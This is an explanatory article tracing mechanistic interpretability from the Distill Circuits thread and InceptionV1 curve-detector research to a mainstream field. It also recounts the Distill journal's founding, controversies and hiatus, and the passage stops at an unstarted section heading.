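# How mechanistic interpretability grew from the Distill circuits papers into a mainstream research field

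## What circuits research is and what counts as mainstream

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and computations. Image classifiers and chatbots are both neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. The field grew out of circuits research, a project that six researchers at the AI company OpenAI introduced in March 2020. They studied an image classifier almost neuron by neuron and traced how small groups of neurons combine to recognise a curve, a dog's head or a car. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, counts their lead author, Chris Olah, among the first people to attempt a systematic programme of this kind. Five years later, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had teams working on mechanistic interpretability, and academics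 ran workshops on it.

### A program that nobody wrote

Engineers choose a network's architecture (how many layers it has and how they are connected) and an objective, such as naming the object in a photograph. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's numbers, example by example, to improve its score. Engineers do not write the rules the network uses to recognise a dog. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

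To make ordinary software, a programmer starts from a goal, writes source code with named variables, and compiles it into a binary file that the machine runs. Training a neural network turns the goal directly into the network's final parameters, without any source code in between, as Olah explained in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

Training sets a network's weights, or parameters. Each weight determines how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. For example, a positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector makes the car detector respond more when a wheel appears. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every picture while the weights stay the same. A curve-detecting neuron has a high activation when a curve crosses its part of the image and a low one for a straight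 line. Anyone with access to the model can read all of these numbers. For this reason, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that "black box" is the wrong name for such a model. He thinks the problem is that nobody knows what the numbers mean.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) was the first attempt to define features and circuits, which it proposed as units of analysis. It used InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Distill, the online journal that hosted the project, described that as few enough for a group to work through. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear. Formally, it is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The simplest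 case is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one InceptionV1 circuit, window detectors excite a car detector from the upper part of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it from the lower part.

To find out what a neuron responds to, the team often used feature visualization, which starts from random noise and alters the image step by step until it activates the neuron strongly. Olah later compared the resulting pictures to variable names, which are useful labels but weak proof. The better evidence for curve detectors came from rebuilding them. The researchers wrote down the algorithm they believed the weights carried out, set new weights by hand to match it, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They also acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

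### Too many features for the neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

Olah and colleagues suspected that such neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. They had seen this in InceptionV1, which forms a clean car detector in one layer and in the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

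Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. For example, five features can share a plane, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, and each feature is measured by projecting the activation onto its direction. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, its neighbour B gives a false reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, which a threshold can filter out. If B's other neighbour, C, is also active at strength 1, B reads 0.62 although it is absent, while A and C each read only 0.19 because they point in nearly opposite directions. Olah described experiments in which toy networks packed five features into two dimensions once the features were sparse enough. He expected the field's usefulness for safety to depend on whether the problem of superposition could be solved, and sparse autoencoders later became the best-known attempt.

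Two other tools, probes and activation patching, recur throughout the field's history. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether they contain some information, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Probes are older than mechanistic interpretability and take little compute to train, but they don't show whether the model uses the information they detect. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run a language model on "The Louvre is in the city of" and on "The Prado is in the city of", then copy one internal activation from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Madrid to Paris, that activation helps cause the answer.

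### How far the software comparison goes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. A network's parameters correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the contents of memory, and a feature to a variable. The comparison addresses an old worry that there are far too many possible images for anyone to learn what a network does by trying inputs. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to try, but reverse engineers can still understand them because code is a finite description of behaviour over all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, though a very long one.

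The comparison is weaker for variables. Most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing, so an engineer can usually tell where one variable ends and the next begins, but polysemantic neurons have no such boundaries. Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to separate. Olah considered defining a feature as a property that humans can articulate, but this rules out anything humans fail to grasp. He also considered defining it as any function of the input, but this allows arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". He leaned towards "the independent units a representation can be decomposed into" and conceded that this was fuzzy. Two years later, Bereska and Gavves (2024) still called the concept central yet elusive in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*.

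A person wrote the source code of a compiled program, so a readable version once existed, but a neural network may never have had one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a model that predicts the next word of a text better than people do, though it is one hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. This suggests that such models do not process language as people do. Nanda prefers a comparison with biology. Evolution and training both produce intricate structure with no pressure to make it legible, and biologists have learned a great deal about cells without a complete account of any of them.

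### Why "mechanistic"

When Olah began this work in 2018, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps. A saliency map shades each pixel of one image by its influence on the network's answer. In the simplest version, if S is the network's score for "dog", pixel x gets the brightness |∂S/∂x|, the size of the change in the score per small change in that pixel. The resulting heat map might be brightest around the dog's muzzle. It describes the network's behaviour near a single image but doesn't show what the network computes between the pixels and the score.

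By then saliency maps had a credibility problem. Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that some popular kinds barely changed when a network's trained weights were replaced with random ones, so those maps could hardly explain what the network had learned. Olah has recalled that shortly before he left the research group Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". To persuade such skeptics to take a second look, Olah chose the word "mechanistic" for the study of how a network's weights map to algorithms. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term's first public use to the Circuits thread, the series of articles that *Zoom In* opened.

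The contrast made sense in vision research but much less in language research, which Olah's group and its followers took up in 2021. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of human language by computer, had been using probes, attention maps and the analysis of single neurons since about 2016. The newcomers continued that work in their goals and methods, often without citing it, which later led to disputes over credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older NLP community, argue that the word "mechanistic" lost technical precision in the move and came to indicate who had done the research. They distinguish four uses of the word, and two kinds of paper fit some of these uses but not others.

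| Meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" | What it covers | The ROME paper | A feature study without causal tests, from the newer community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside the network | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the community that formed around circuits research | No | Yes |
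| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, above all on language models | Yes | Yes |

In a 2022 paper usually called ROME, Kevin Meng and colleagues used activation patching to locate facts inside a language model, then edited the model to change them. Few papers seem to fit the narrow technical meaning better. Yet Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the guide from which many newcomers learned the field, listed activation patching as mechanistic but, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, placed ROME outside mechanistic interpretability. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wondered in 2024 whether the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network".

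While common usage of "mechanistic interpretability" has widened, some theorists have tried to narrow the term. One proposal requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude even induction heads, among the field's best-known findings. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from one position in a text to another, and induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. After "ABABA", they find the earlier A, look at what followed it, and predict B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would admit only explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about the model itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reserves the term for explaining a circuit's components and excludes finding the circuit, although the term was invented to describe circuit analysis.

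### Counting a field with loose edges

Any figure for the field's size depends on which meaning is used. Under the broad cultural meaning, the field was not tiny in 2020. NLP interpretability had had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and the main computational linguistics conference gave the subject a track in 2020. Only under the narrow cultural meaning did the field start with a handful of people. Paper counts are also imprecise when they rely on keywords. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) sorted 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences by keywords drawn mainly from titles and authors' own labels. This method will tend to miss circuit analyses that go by another name, and will include any paper that borrows a fashionable term. The conferences themselves also grew, from 6,389 accepted papers in 2020 to 19,800 in 2025,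 so a topic that merely tripled its output over those years did not increase its share.

A better test of whether a field has become mainstream is whether people outside the founding circle can make a living in it and find a use for it. Five signs of this are open to observation:

1. Paid posts, such as those on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.
2. Recurring venues. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted its first workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024.
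3. Dedicated funding. By 2024, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving where it does most good, had distributed millions of dollars in grants for it.
4. Training routes. The mentoring programme MATS, which began in 2021, became a main way in for people from outside machine learning.
5. Use by outsiders. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025) takes the field's methods to a question from the study of political language.

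The five signs concern people, money and habits. A field could show all five even if its findings were wrong or had no practical use, so the quality of its results needs a separate test.

The commonly cited estimate of the field's size comes from the 80,000 Hours interview of 2025. Its host, Rob Wiblin, said that the field had grown from "probably a handful" of people five years earlier to "potentially hundreds". He said this while introducing a guest, hedged both numbers, and gave neither a count nor a definition of who qualifies. Author lists make the estimate plausible. *Zoom In* had six authors, all at one company, while the survey by Barez and colleagues has 27, from more than fifteen universities, companies and institutes. Several of the 27 come from the older NLP community. "Hundreds" is probably the right order of magnitude for the field in its narrow cultural sense, but it is too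 imprecise for calculating a growth rate.

### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

The dates up to 2024 largely follow the slides that Saphra and Wiegreffe presented with their paper.

- **2015–2017:** Researchers in vision and language begin to inspect single neurons and to train probes. *Distill* starts publishing in 2017.
- **2018:** Olah tries to read the workings of neurons from their weights. In November the first BlackboxNLP workshop takes place.
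- **March 2020:** *Zoom In* opens the Circuits thread.
- **April 2021:** The Circuits thread publishes its last articles.
- **December 2021:** Anthropic starts a successor series on language models, the Transformer Circuits thread.
- **March 2022:** Anthropic publishes its report on induction heads.
- **2023:** MIT hosts a workshop, and papers that call themselves mechanistic interpretability reach a major academic conference. In October Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small language model.
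- **2024:** ICML and a group of New England researchers each hold a first workshop on the subject.
- **January 2026:** MIT Technology Review (2026) names mechanistic interpretability among its ten breakthrough technologies of the year.

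## Distill, the journal that published the first circuits papers

*Zoom In* and the rest of the Circuits thread appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Shan Carter and Chris Olah, then both at Google Brain, launched it on 20 March 2017 with the backing of Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In Google's announcement, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that people who wrote good explanations or built interactive diagrams got little reward for it. No machine learning venue specialised in such work, so much of it did not count as the "real academic contributions" that bring a researcher support.

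The editors set Distill up so that academics would recognise it as a journal. It had an ISSN, the serial number libraries use for periodicals, and its articles appeared in Google Scholar. It sent submissions to peer reviewers. It also turned away work that had already appeared elsewhere in much the same form, because the editors thought Distill had to follow academic custom to make unusual work respectable.

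Olah had a personal reason to want this. His blog posts on neural networks had more than two million reads, and some university courses used them. Yet Olah (2017) wrote in a farewell post that his work often felt illegitimate, since he mostly explained what other people had discovered. He used the term "research debt" for the confusion that builds up when researchers rush out results without explaining them, and he hoped that "research distiller" could become a career.

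The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, gives its years of operation as 2016 to 2021, although the journal launched in 2017. The editors had run it informally for several months before the launch, and its first article is dated September 2016. They used both starting points in their 2021 closing statement, writing that they had supported authors for five years and tested their theory about journals for four.

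### Backers, volunteers and prize money

The four organisations mostly let Distill use their names and some of their people's time. No company promised in the launch announcements to fund the running of the journal. According to Brockman and Karpathy (2017), OpenAI's support consisted of its researcher Andrej Karpathy joining the steering committee and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, contributing to a prize fund. DeepMind also sponsored the prize, and its researcher Shakir Mohamed joined the committee (Mohamed and King, 2017). YC Research's member was Michael Nielsen, a long-standing advocate of open science. Nielsen (2017) credited Olah and Carter with the journal's "overall vision and execution".

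Committee members helped find outside editors when the regular ones had a conflict of interest. The editors did the daily work unpaid, on top of their research jobs.

The prize had its own budget and was legally separate from the journal. Distill planned awards of $10,000 each for clear explanations of machine learning, wherever they had appeared. Olah, Brockman, DeepMind, Google Brain head Jeff Dean, and Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) funded the prize with a $125,000 endowment, of which Olah gave $25,000.

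Open Philanthropy gave the same amount in March 2017 and agreed to administer the prize. It classed the grant under risks from advanced AI. In its grant record, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, it hoped to encourage a culture of understanding machine learning systems fully and to get to know researchers who could write clearly about them. Better interpretability was a possible benefit but "not a major consideration". Open Philanthropy also estimated a 60% chance that the prize would go ahead just as well without its money. The grant is therefore poor evidence that funders had already chosen interpretability as a cause.

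The prize went badly. The first round drew 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good way to judge them. They had aimed to decide by the end of February 2018, but in August they still had no winner and set a new deadline of Thanksgiving. They left the prize out of their 2021 list of Distill's achievements.

### Web pages, public reviews and unpaid help

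Distill articles were web pages, and the best of them let readers experiment. Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), for example, explains a technique that speeds up training by letting each adjustment carry over some of the direction of the previous ones. Readers could change the settings in its diagrams and watch the effect. In an editorial update, Distill (2018) reported that Goh had found gaps in his own understanding while building one of its diagrams. Other articles linked to notebooks, pages of code that readers could run in a browser to repeat or change an experiment. By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles that linked to them.

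Authors kept an article's text, code and figures in a repository on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing software. Distill's guide for authors described three stages of review. An editor first took one to four weeks to decide whether the submission suited the journal. Outside reviewers then spent one to three months judging its writing and design as well as its science, and posted their comments as GitHub issues, which programmers use to report software faults. If Distill accepted the article, it made the repository and the reviews public. Readers could still raise objections after publication, and the editors could display a serious one in the margin if the author did not address it.

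Few researchers had the design skills for such an article. According to the guide, a good one often took authors more than 100 hours. In the early years the editors also redrew diagrams, improved the prose and helped to shape the argument. In 2018 they estimated that this work could take them 20 to 80 hours per article, and in 2021 they recalled spending more than 50 hours on some early papers.

As a result, Distill had published only 12 papers by August 2018. They had attracted over a million readers and averaged 23 citations each, an average that would have put Distill in the top 2% of indexed journals, though the editors admitted that its small output made the comparison flattering. That same month, they removed mentoring from the review policy because they could not keep it up.

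### Publishing a research programme in instalments

Circuits research was awkward to publish at conferences, where a paper usually presents a finished result within a page limit. A single family of curve-detecting neurons is a very small subject for such a paper, and an account of the whole network would take years. For the circuits project, Distill tried a format called a thread, a growing collection of short articles on a narrow topic, interspersed with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could join the discussion on Slack. The editors compared the format to a mixture of a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays. They planned to try two threads and warned that the idea might turn out to be terrible.

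The thread format let the circuits group devote an article to one family of neurons and refer back to it in later ones. Much of their evidence was visual, which suited a web page. *Zoom In* linked neurons to pages that displayed their weights, so readers could look beyond the examples in the article. The format also left room for claims that a conference reviewer might have struck out. Olah and colleagues built *Zoom In* around three claims that they called speculative. They compared them to the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, of which two survived and one was badly wrong. They thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong.

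Threads probably also raised the journal's output. The bibliography site ML Anthology lists three papers for 2018 (*Distill 2018*) and 13 for 2020 (*Distill 2020*). The 13 include at least three instalments of the Circuits thread and two papers on self-organising systems, the subject of the other thread.

A weakness of the arrangement was that people who had already published in the Circuits thread decided which articles could join it. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed, so the founding group had a large say in what counted as circuits research.

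### A house journal for Google?

Kent Anderson, a former publisher of the journal *Science*, argued on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that Distill looked like a corporate vanity project (*Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, 2018). Google employees held 21 of the 26 author credits on the ten items Distill had published by then, and Distill's own editors held 12 of them. Olah had co-written six of the articles, Carter five, and Arvind Satyanarayan one. Satyanarayan became an editor two months after his paper appeared.

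Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organisation, but Anderson found no record of it as a legal entity, and Google owned its web domain. He wrote to the editors and to an adviser and got no answer. When a commenter objected that IBM and Bell Labs had also published house journals, he replied that those journals carried their company's name.

Anderson's two counts overlap, because all three editors worked at Google Brain. Excluding the editors, Google employees held 9 of the remaining 14 credits, which is still a majority but a much less striking one. Ten items are also a small sample. Later in 2018 Distill published *Feature-wise Transformations*, whose seven authors included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and none of the journal's editors. Anderson had less evidence for his suggestion that Google was hiding its role to avoid a publisher's legal liabilities.

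Anderson advised Distill to take on more of a publisher's functions if it wanted to be a true academic journal. The education writer Stephen Downes dismissed the article as the predictable view of a blog that represents publishing companies. He replied that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt.

In an update two months after Anderson's article, the editors attributed the journal's frequent conflicts of interest to a small community in which many people knew each other. Their rules barred editors from handling their own papers. In such cases, they appointed an acting editor who came from the same community but was at arm's length from the authors, and they made that editor's name public if the article was published.

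By 2021, Distill's editors were defending their practice of publishing their own articles in the journal. They wrote that few people cared enough about interactive explanation to spend weeks on an article, so it was natural that some of those people also ran the journal. Some had become editors only after publishing in it. The editors had also held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value, only because of how publishing them would look. They blamed the journal structure, which they said "turns a public good into an appearance of corruption".

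### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which they later made indefinite. In their announcement (Distill, 2021), they described the journal as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. They had expected that a journal would let people earn ordinary academic rewards for explanations and interactive articles, and that more people would then produce such work.

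They no longer believed this. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones did not, even if it was in a journal. They had also concluded that a shortage of venues held authors back less than the enormous effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skill the articles required. These were the editors' judgements after four years of work, and they offered no figures on hiring or promotion to support them.

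Several volunteers had also burned out, and the editors thought the journal's structure was partly to blame. An editor who had spent 50 hours improving someone's article then had to accept or reject it. Authors sometimes offered co-authorship in return for this help, but a co-author could not judge the article independently, and accepting the offer would have revived the complaint that editors published their own work. The editors had also set standards they could not meet and constantly felt they were falling short, and reviews became slow. They considered handing the journal to someone else but preferred to preserve it as it was, and they worried that a half-hearted Distill might discourage others from starting something better.

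The editors advised most authors to publish their own work. Physicists and machine learning researchers already did so on arXiv, a server where authors post papers without waiting for a journal, but arXiv did not support interactive pages. For interactive articles, the editors pointed to the researcher David Ha and his collaborators, who had used Distill's free template to build a website for a single article. Because such a site belongs to no single author or employer, it could replace the neutral venue that Distill had offered to authors from different institutions. Self-publication is also fast and lets authors choose the length and form of an article.

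The most obvious loss was peer review. The editors doubted that it caught many errors, and they preferred to concentrate it on important or controversial papers, where they had seen reviewers work much harder. They found that authors often got faster and more useful comments by asking colleagues than they would have from a journal. This works best for authors with knowledgeable colleagues. The editors acknowledged that journal review can give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere, and that it can push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism.

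### What Distill did for interpretability

The editors still thought Distill had done a lot of good. They credited its mentoring, its template, the articles by people involved in it, and the encouragement and community it gave authors, none of which depended on Distill being a journal.

The history of circuits research largely supports them. Distill's founders had wanted to help people whose careers depended on academic credit, but *Zoom In* came from OpenAI, where researchers could pursue circuits without a university's approval. Distill's large readership is also hard to attribute to its status as a journal. It counted 2.9 million views by August 2018, but Olah's blog had drawn over two million before the journal opened, and many of those readers would probably have followed him to any website.

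The case for Distill as a community is stronger. Four of *Zoom In*'s six authors had written for the journal before. Olah, Carter and Ludwig Schubert had worked together on visualising networks, while Goh's article was about momentum and unrelated to interpretability. By 2020 the four also shared an employer, so the journal was only one of their connections.

In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) said the Slack channel had more than 300members, with about 20 active participants and about ten researchers from several institutions working on circuits projects. Fewer of them published in the thread, which lists nine participants, compared with six authors on *Zoom In*.

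Five months after Distill's hiatus began, Anthropic started the Transformer Circuits Thread on its own website. The thread kept the format of interactive articles published in instalments, but it was not part of a journal.

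## Circuits research at Google Brain and OpenAI, 2015 to 2021

The circuits researchers published in Distill but worked at Google and then OpenAI. Their work began with DeepDream, a 2015 Google project that used an image classifier to make hallucinatory pictures, and ended with the last articles of the Circuits thread in April 2021. Over those six years, they went from visualizing what a network detects to reading small algorithms in its weights. Chris Olah took part throughout.

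### Olah's route to Google Brain

Olah has no university degree. He was a first-year student in Toronto when police mistook an acquaintance's home chemistry and electronics lab for a bomb workshop. As he recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), he went to the acquaintance's bail hearings and then took a year off to attend the trial, where the man was acquitted of all charges.

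In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which funded people under 20 to work on ambitious projects instead of studying. He received $100,000 to spend two years on work of his choice. He thought the endorsement mattered more than the money, because the adults in his life had opposed his plans until someone funded them.

Olah's early contributions to machine learning were mostly illustrations of difficult ideas. For a while he may have been the best in the world at combining art with technical expertise, though he didn't consider himself exceptional at either. He then spent four years at Google Brain.

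Olah first tried to understand neural networks using topology, the mathematics of shape, to describe how a network bends its data, but this worked only for trivial networks. He also tried reducing a layer's activations to a few dimensions, with little success. He settled on working out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect, an approach he called "almost stupidly simple" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

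### Making a picture of what a neuron detects

DeepDream grew out of Alexander Mordvintsev's experiments at Google, and Olah was second author on the article that introduced it. The program repeatedly alters a photograph to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of a neural network already responds to, so a cloud that faintly resembles a dog gradually turns into one. The results spread widely online, and several neuroscientists wrote to ask whether DeepDream could explain what people see on drugs.

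In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert used the same idea to study individual parts of a network. Feature visualization holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image, the reverse of training. To visualize one neuron, the program starts from noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and changes every pixel slightly to raise it. It repeats this step many times.

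Without constraints, the program tends to produce fine static that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. Researchers prevent this with regularisation, which favours legible images. For example, they can maximise a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets how much those differences count. Static has a high R, so this penalty favours smoother images. Researchers can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. However, too much regularisation makes it hard to tell whether part of an image reflects the neuron or the constraint.

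The advantage of an optimised image over photographs is that everything in it is there because it raised the neuron's activation. In his 2020 conference talk, Olah gave the example of a neuron that fires for photographs of dogs' heads but might be detecting only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimised image contained eyes, a snout and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which favours the dog-head explanation. But the method exaggerates some features. For example, a curve detector responds more when the colours on either side of the curve differ, so its image has garish colours that a real curve doesn't have to have.

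Two later articles in Distill applied feature visualization to whole layers and whole images. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined this technique with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an answer. *Activation Atlas* (2019) turned millions of activations from an image classifier into pictures and arranged them as a map that readers could explore. Both articles showed what a network represents at a given layer, but not how it computes that representation from the previous layer.

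Olah started on that problem in 2018 by looking at the weights of single neurons. Gabriel Goh then found a recurring pattern in which negative weights make a neuron more specialised. Nick Cammarata extended the work to larger circuits, and Schubert analysed an unexpected family of neurons.

### Colleagues who doubted the premise

A colleague who had worked with Olah for many years told him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was bullshit. Olah suspected that quite a few others agreed but were too polite to say so. He recounted the story in a 2023 talk and invited skeptics in the audience to argue with him afterwards.

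Skeptics had serious arguments. Several papers had proposed that image classifiers rely mainly on texture and local patterns, in which case a "dog-head detector" might only be detecting fur. Others had found that interpretable neurons mattered less to a network than uninterpretable ones. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this literature in *Zoom In* and admitted that interpretability researchers worried about being dismissed as unscientific.

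The field also had no agreed way to settle such disputes. Some researchers wanted a benchmark that would score interpretability methods, and others wanted to test whether the methods helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute. A claim about a whole network is hard to test, but someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

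### Three claims and the evidence for them

*Zoom In* made three claims. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that researchers can study them rigorously. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously. The third, which Olah and colleagues called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

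The team supported the first claim with a few examples from InceptionV1 and its experience of studying neurons for thousands of hours. The best example for answering skeptics may be the high-low frequency detectors, a family of neurons that Schubert analysed. They respond when one side of their patch of the image is finely detailed and the other is smooth, as happens where a sharp object meets a blurred background. The team found them confusing at first and simple later. Nobody had predicted them, so the researchers were not merely finding what they had looked for.

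Olah and colleagues concluded that the typical neuron, or at least the typical direction in a layer, is understandable. But three months later Olah reported that the team understood only about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". They understood about 80% of the neurons in the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and curves, so the share must have been much lower in the later layers. The remaining neurons may have been understandable too, but the team had not yet shown it.

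The evidence for circuits was more surprising. InceptionV1 recognises a dog's head from either side using two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, rather than by detecting any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The researchers also found that the positions of the weights matter, so that a neuron for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the side where it should be. To test their explanation, they removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

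Universality had the weakest support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. However, two neurons in different networks can respond to many of the same images without detecting the same thing, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector often would. Demonstrating universality would require matching features across several layers and then showing that the same weights connect them.

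Olah was bolder by 2021, when he told 80,000 Hours that the same circuits form again and again. He added that networks trained on different images diverge in their later layers. In his 2020 talk, he had mentioned an apparent exception to the first claim, which was that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed mostly not to learn meaningful features.

If universality holds, researchers can build a catalogue of features, which Olah and colleagues compared to a periodic table, and use it for each new network. If it mostly fails, they have to start again with each new model.

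### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team chose curve detectors for its most thorough investigation partly to persuade skeptics that at least these neurons really detected what they seemed to (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, *Curve Detectors*, 2020). Nearly everyone accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complicated than edges, and researchers can draw as many test images of them as they like.

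They studied ten neurons in a layer called 3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation, and responds less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. As one neuron stops firing, the next starts. Brightness and colour make little difference to their responses.

To study one neuron, 3b:379, in detail, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. The four categories were a curve at the right orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, and a curve more than 45 degrees off. The images that activated the neuron most were reliably curves. They were very rare, because the neuron did not activate in 89% of cases and usually activated only weakly in the rest.

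The weak responses make the result harder to interpret. To judge how much they mattered, the researchers multiplied each activation level by how often it occurred to find its share of the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output, and images that Cammarata had put in the other two categories accounted for the remaining 45%.

The researchers attributed much of this remainder to labelling errors. When they examined which parts of the images had excited the neuron, they often found subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. After hours of looking at curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer trust what he saw. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers used their interpretation of the neuron to correct the labels meant to test that interpretation. Drawn curves give cleaner evidence because their orientation and radius are known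 in advance. Some simple drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs.

The drawings also showed that the curve-detecting neurons were not robust. Barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change their activation by several standard deviations.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The ten detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Consider one detector in 3b and the early curve detectors that feed it. Each early detector reports on every position in a five-by-five grid. If e(φ, p) is the activation of the early detector for orientation φ at position p, and w(φ, p) is the weight that connects it to the later detector, then the later detector's activation is approximately

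max(0, b + Σ w(φ, p) · e(φ, p)),

where b is a constant and the sum runs over all orientations and positions. The formula leaves out an intermediate step in the real network.

When the early detector's orientation matches the later one's, the positive weights between them trace the shape of the curve. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative. So at each point along the path, a small piece of curve excites the later detector if it bends the right way and inhibits it if it bends the wrong way.

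As an invented example, suppose the path has three positions, matching detectors have a weight of +1, opposed detectors have a weight of −1, and b is −2. A full curve activates all three matching detectors at strength 1, so the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the neuron fires. A fragment that activates only one of them gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the neuron outputs as zero. A curve that bends the other way activates the three opposed detectors and gives −3 − 2 = −5, so the neuron would need much more positive input to fire.

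The pattern of weights rotates with the curve detector's preferred orientation, so a rule for one detector gives the rule for the others in its family. This regularity probably made it practical to rebuild the circuit by hand. Olah wrote a small Python program that set, without training, the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, ending in a new set of curve detectors.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested both sets of detectors on drawn curves. The handmade neurons responded roughly as the originals did over a range of radii and orientations. Olah said researchers could even put handwritten weights into the original network in place of the part they had understood.

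The copy's match on drawn curves is strong evidence that the team had found the main algorithm, because an explanation that merely sounded right would have been unlikely to produce working curve detectors. The match does not show that the copy would serve the rest of InceptionV1 equally well on photographs, where the many small weights the team did not understand could matter more.

Researchers have since questioned whether the ten neurons are the right units. The neurons cover orientations unevenly, leaving gaps. Sparse autoencoders fill most of the gaps, but with a separate feature for each narrow range of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead groups several directions into a single block that covers every orientation continuously. On this account, InceptionV1 represents orientation as one continuous quantity, which the ten neurons sample at intervals. The algorithm in the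 weights could still be correct, but the first claim of *Zoom In* would need to allow for features that are not single directions.

### Neurons that respond to words and pictures

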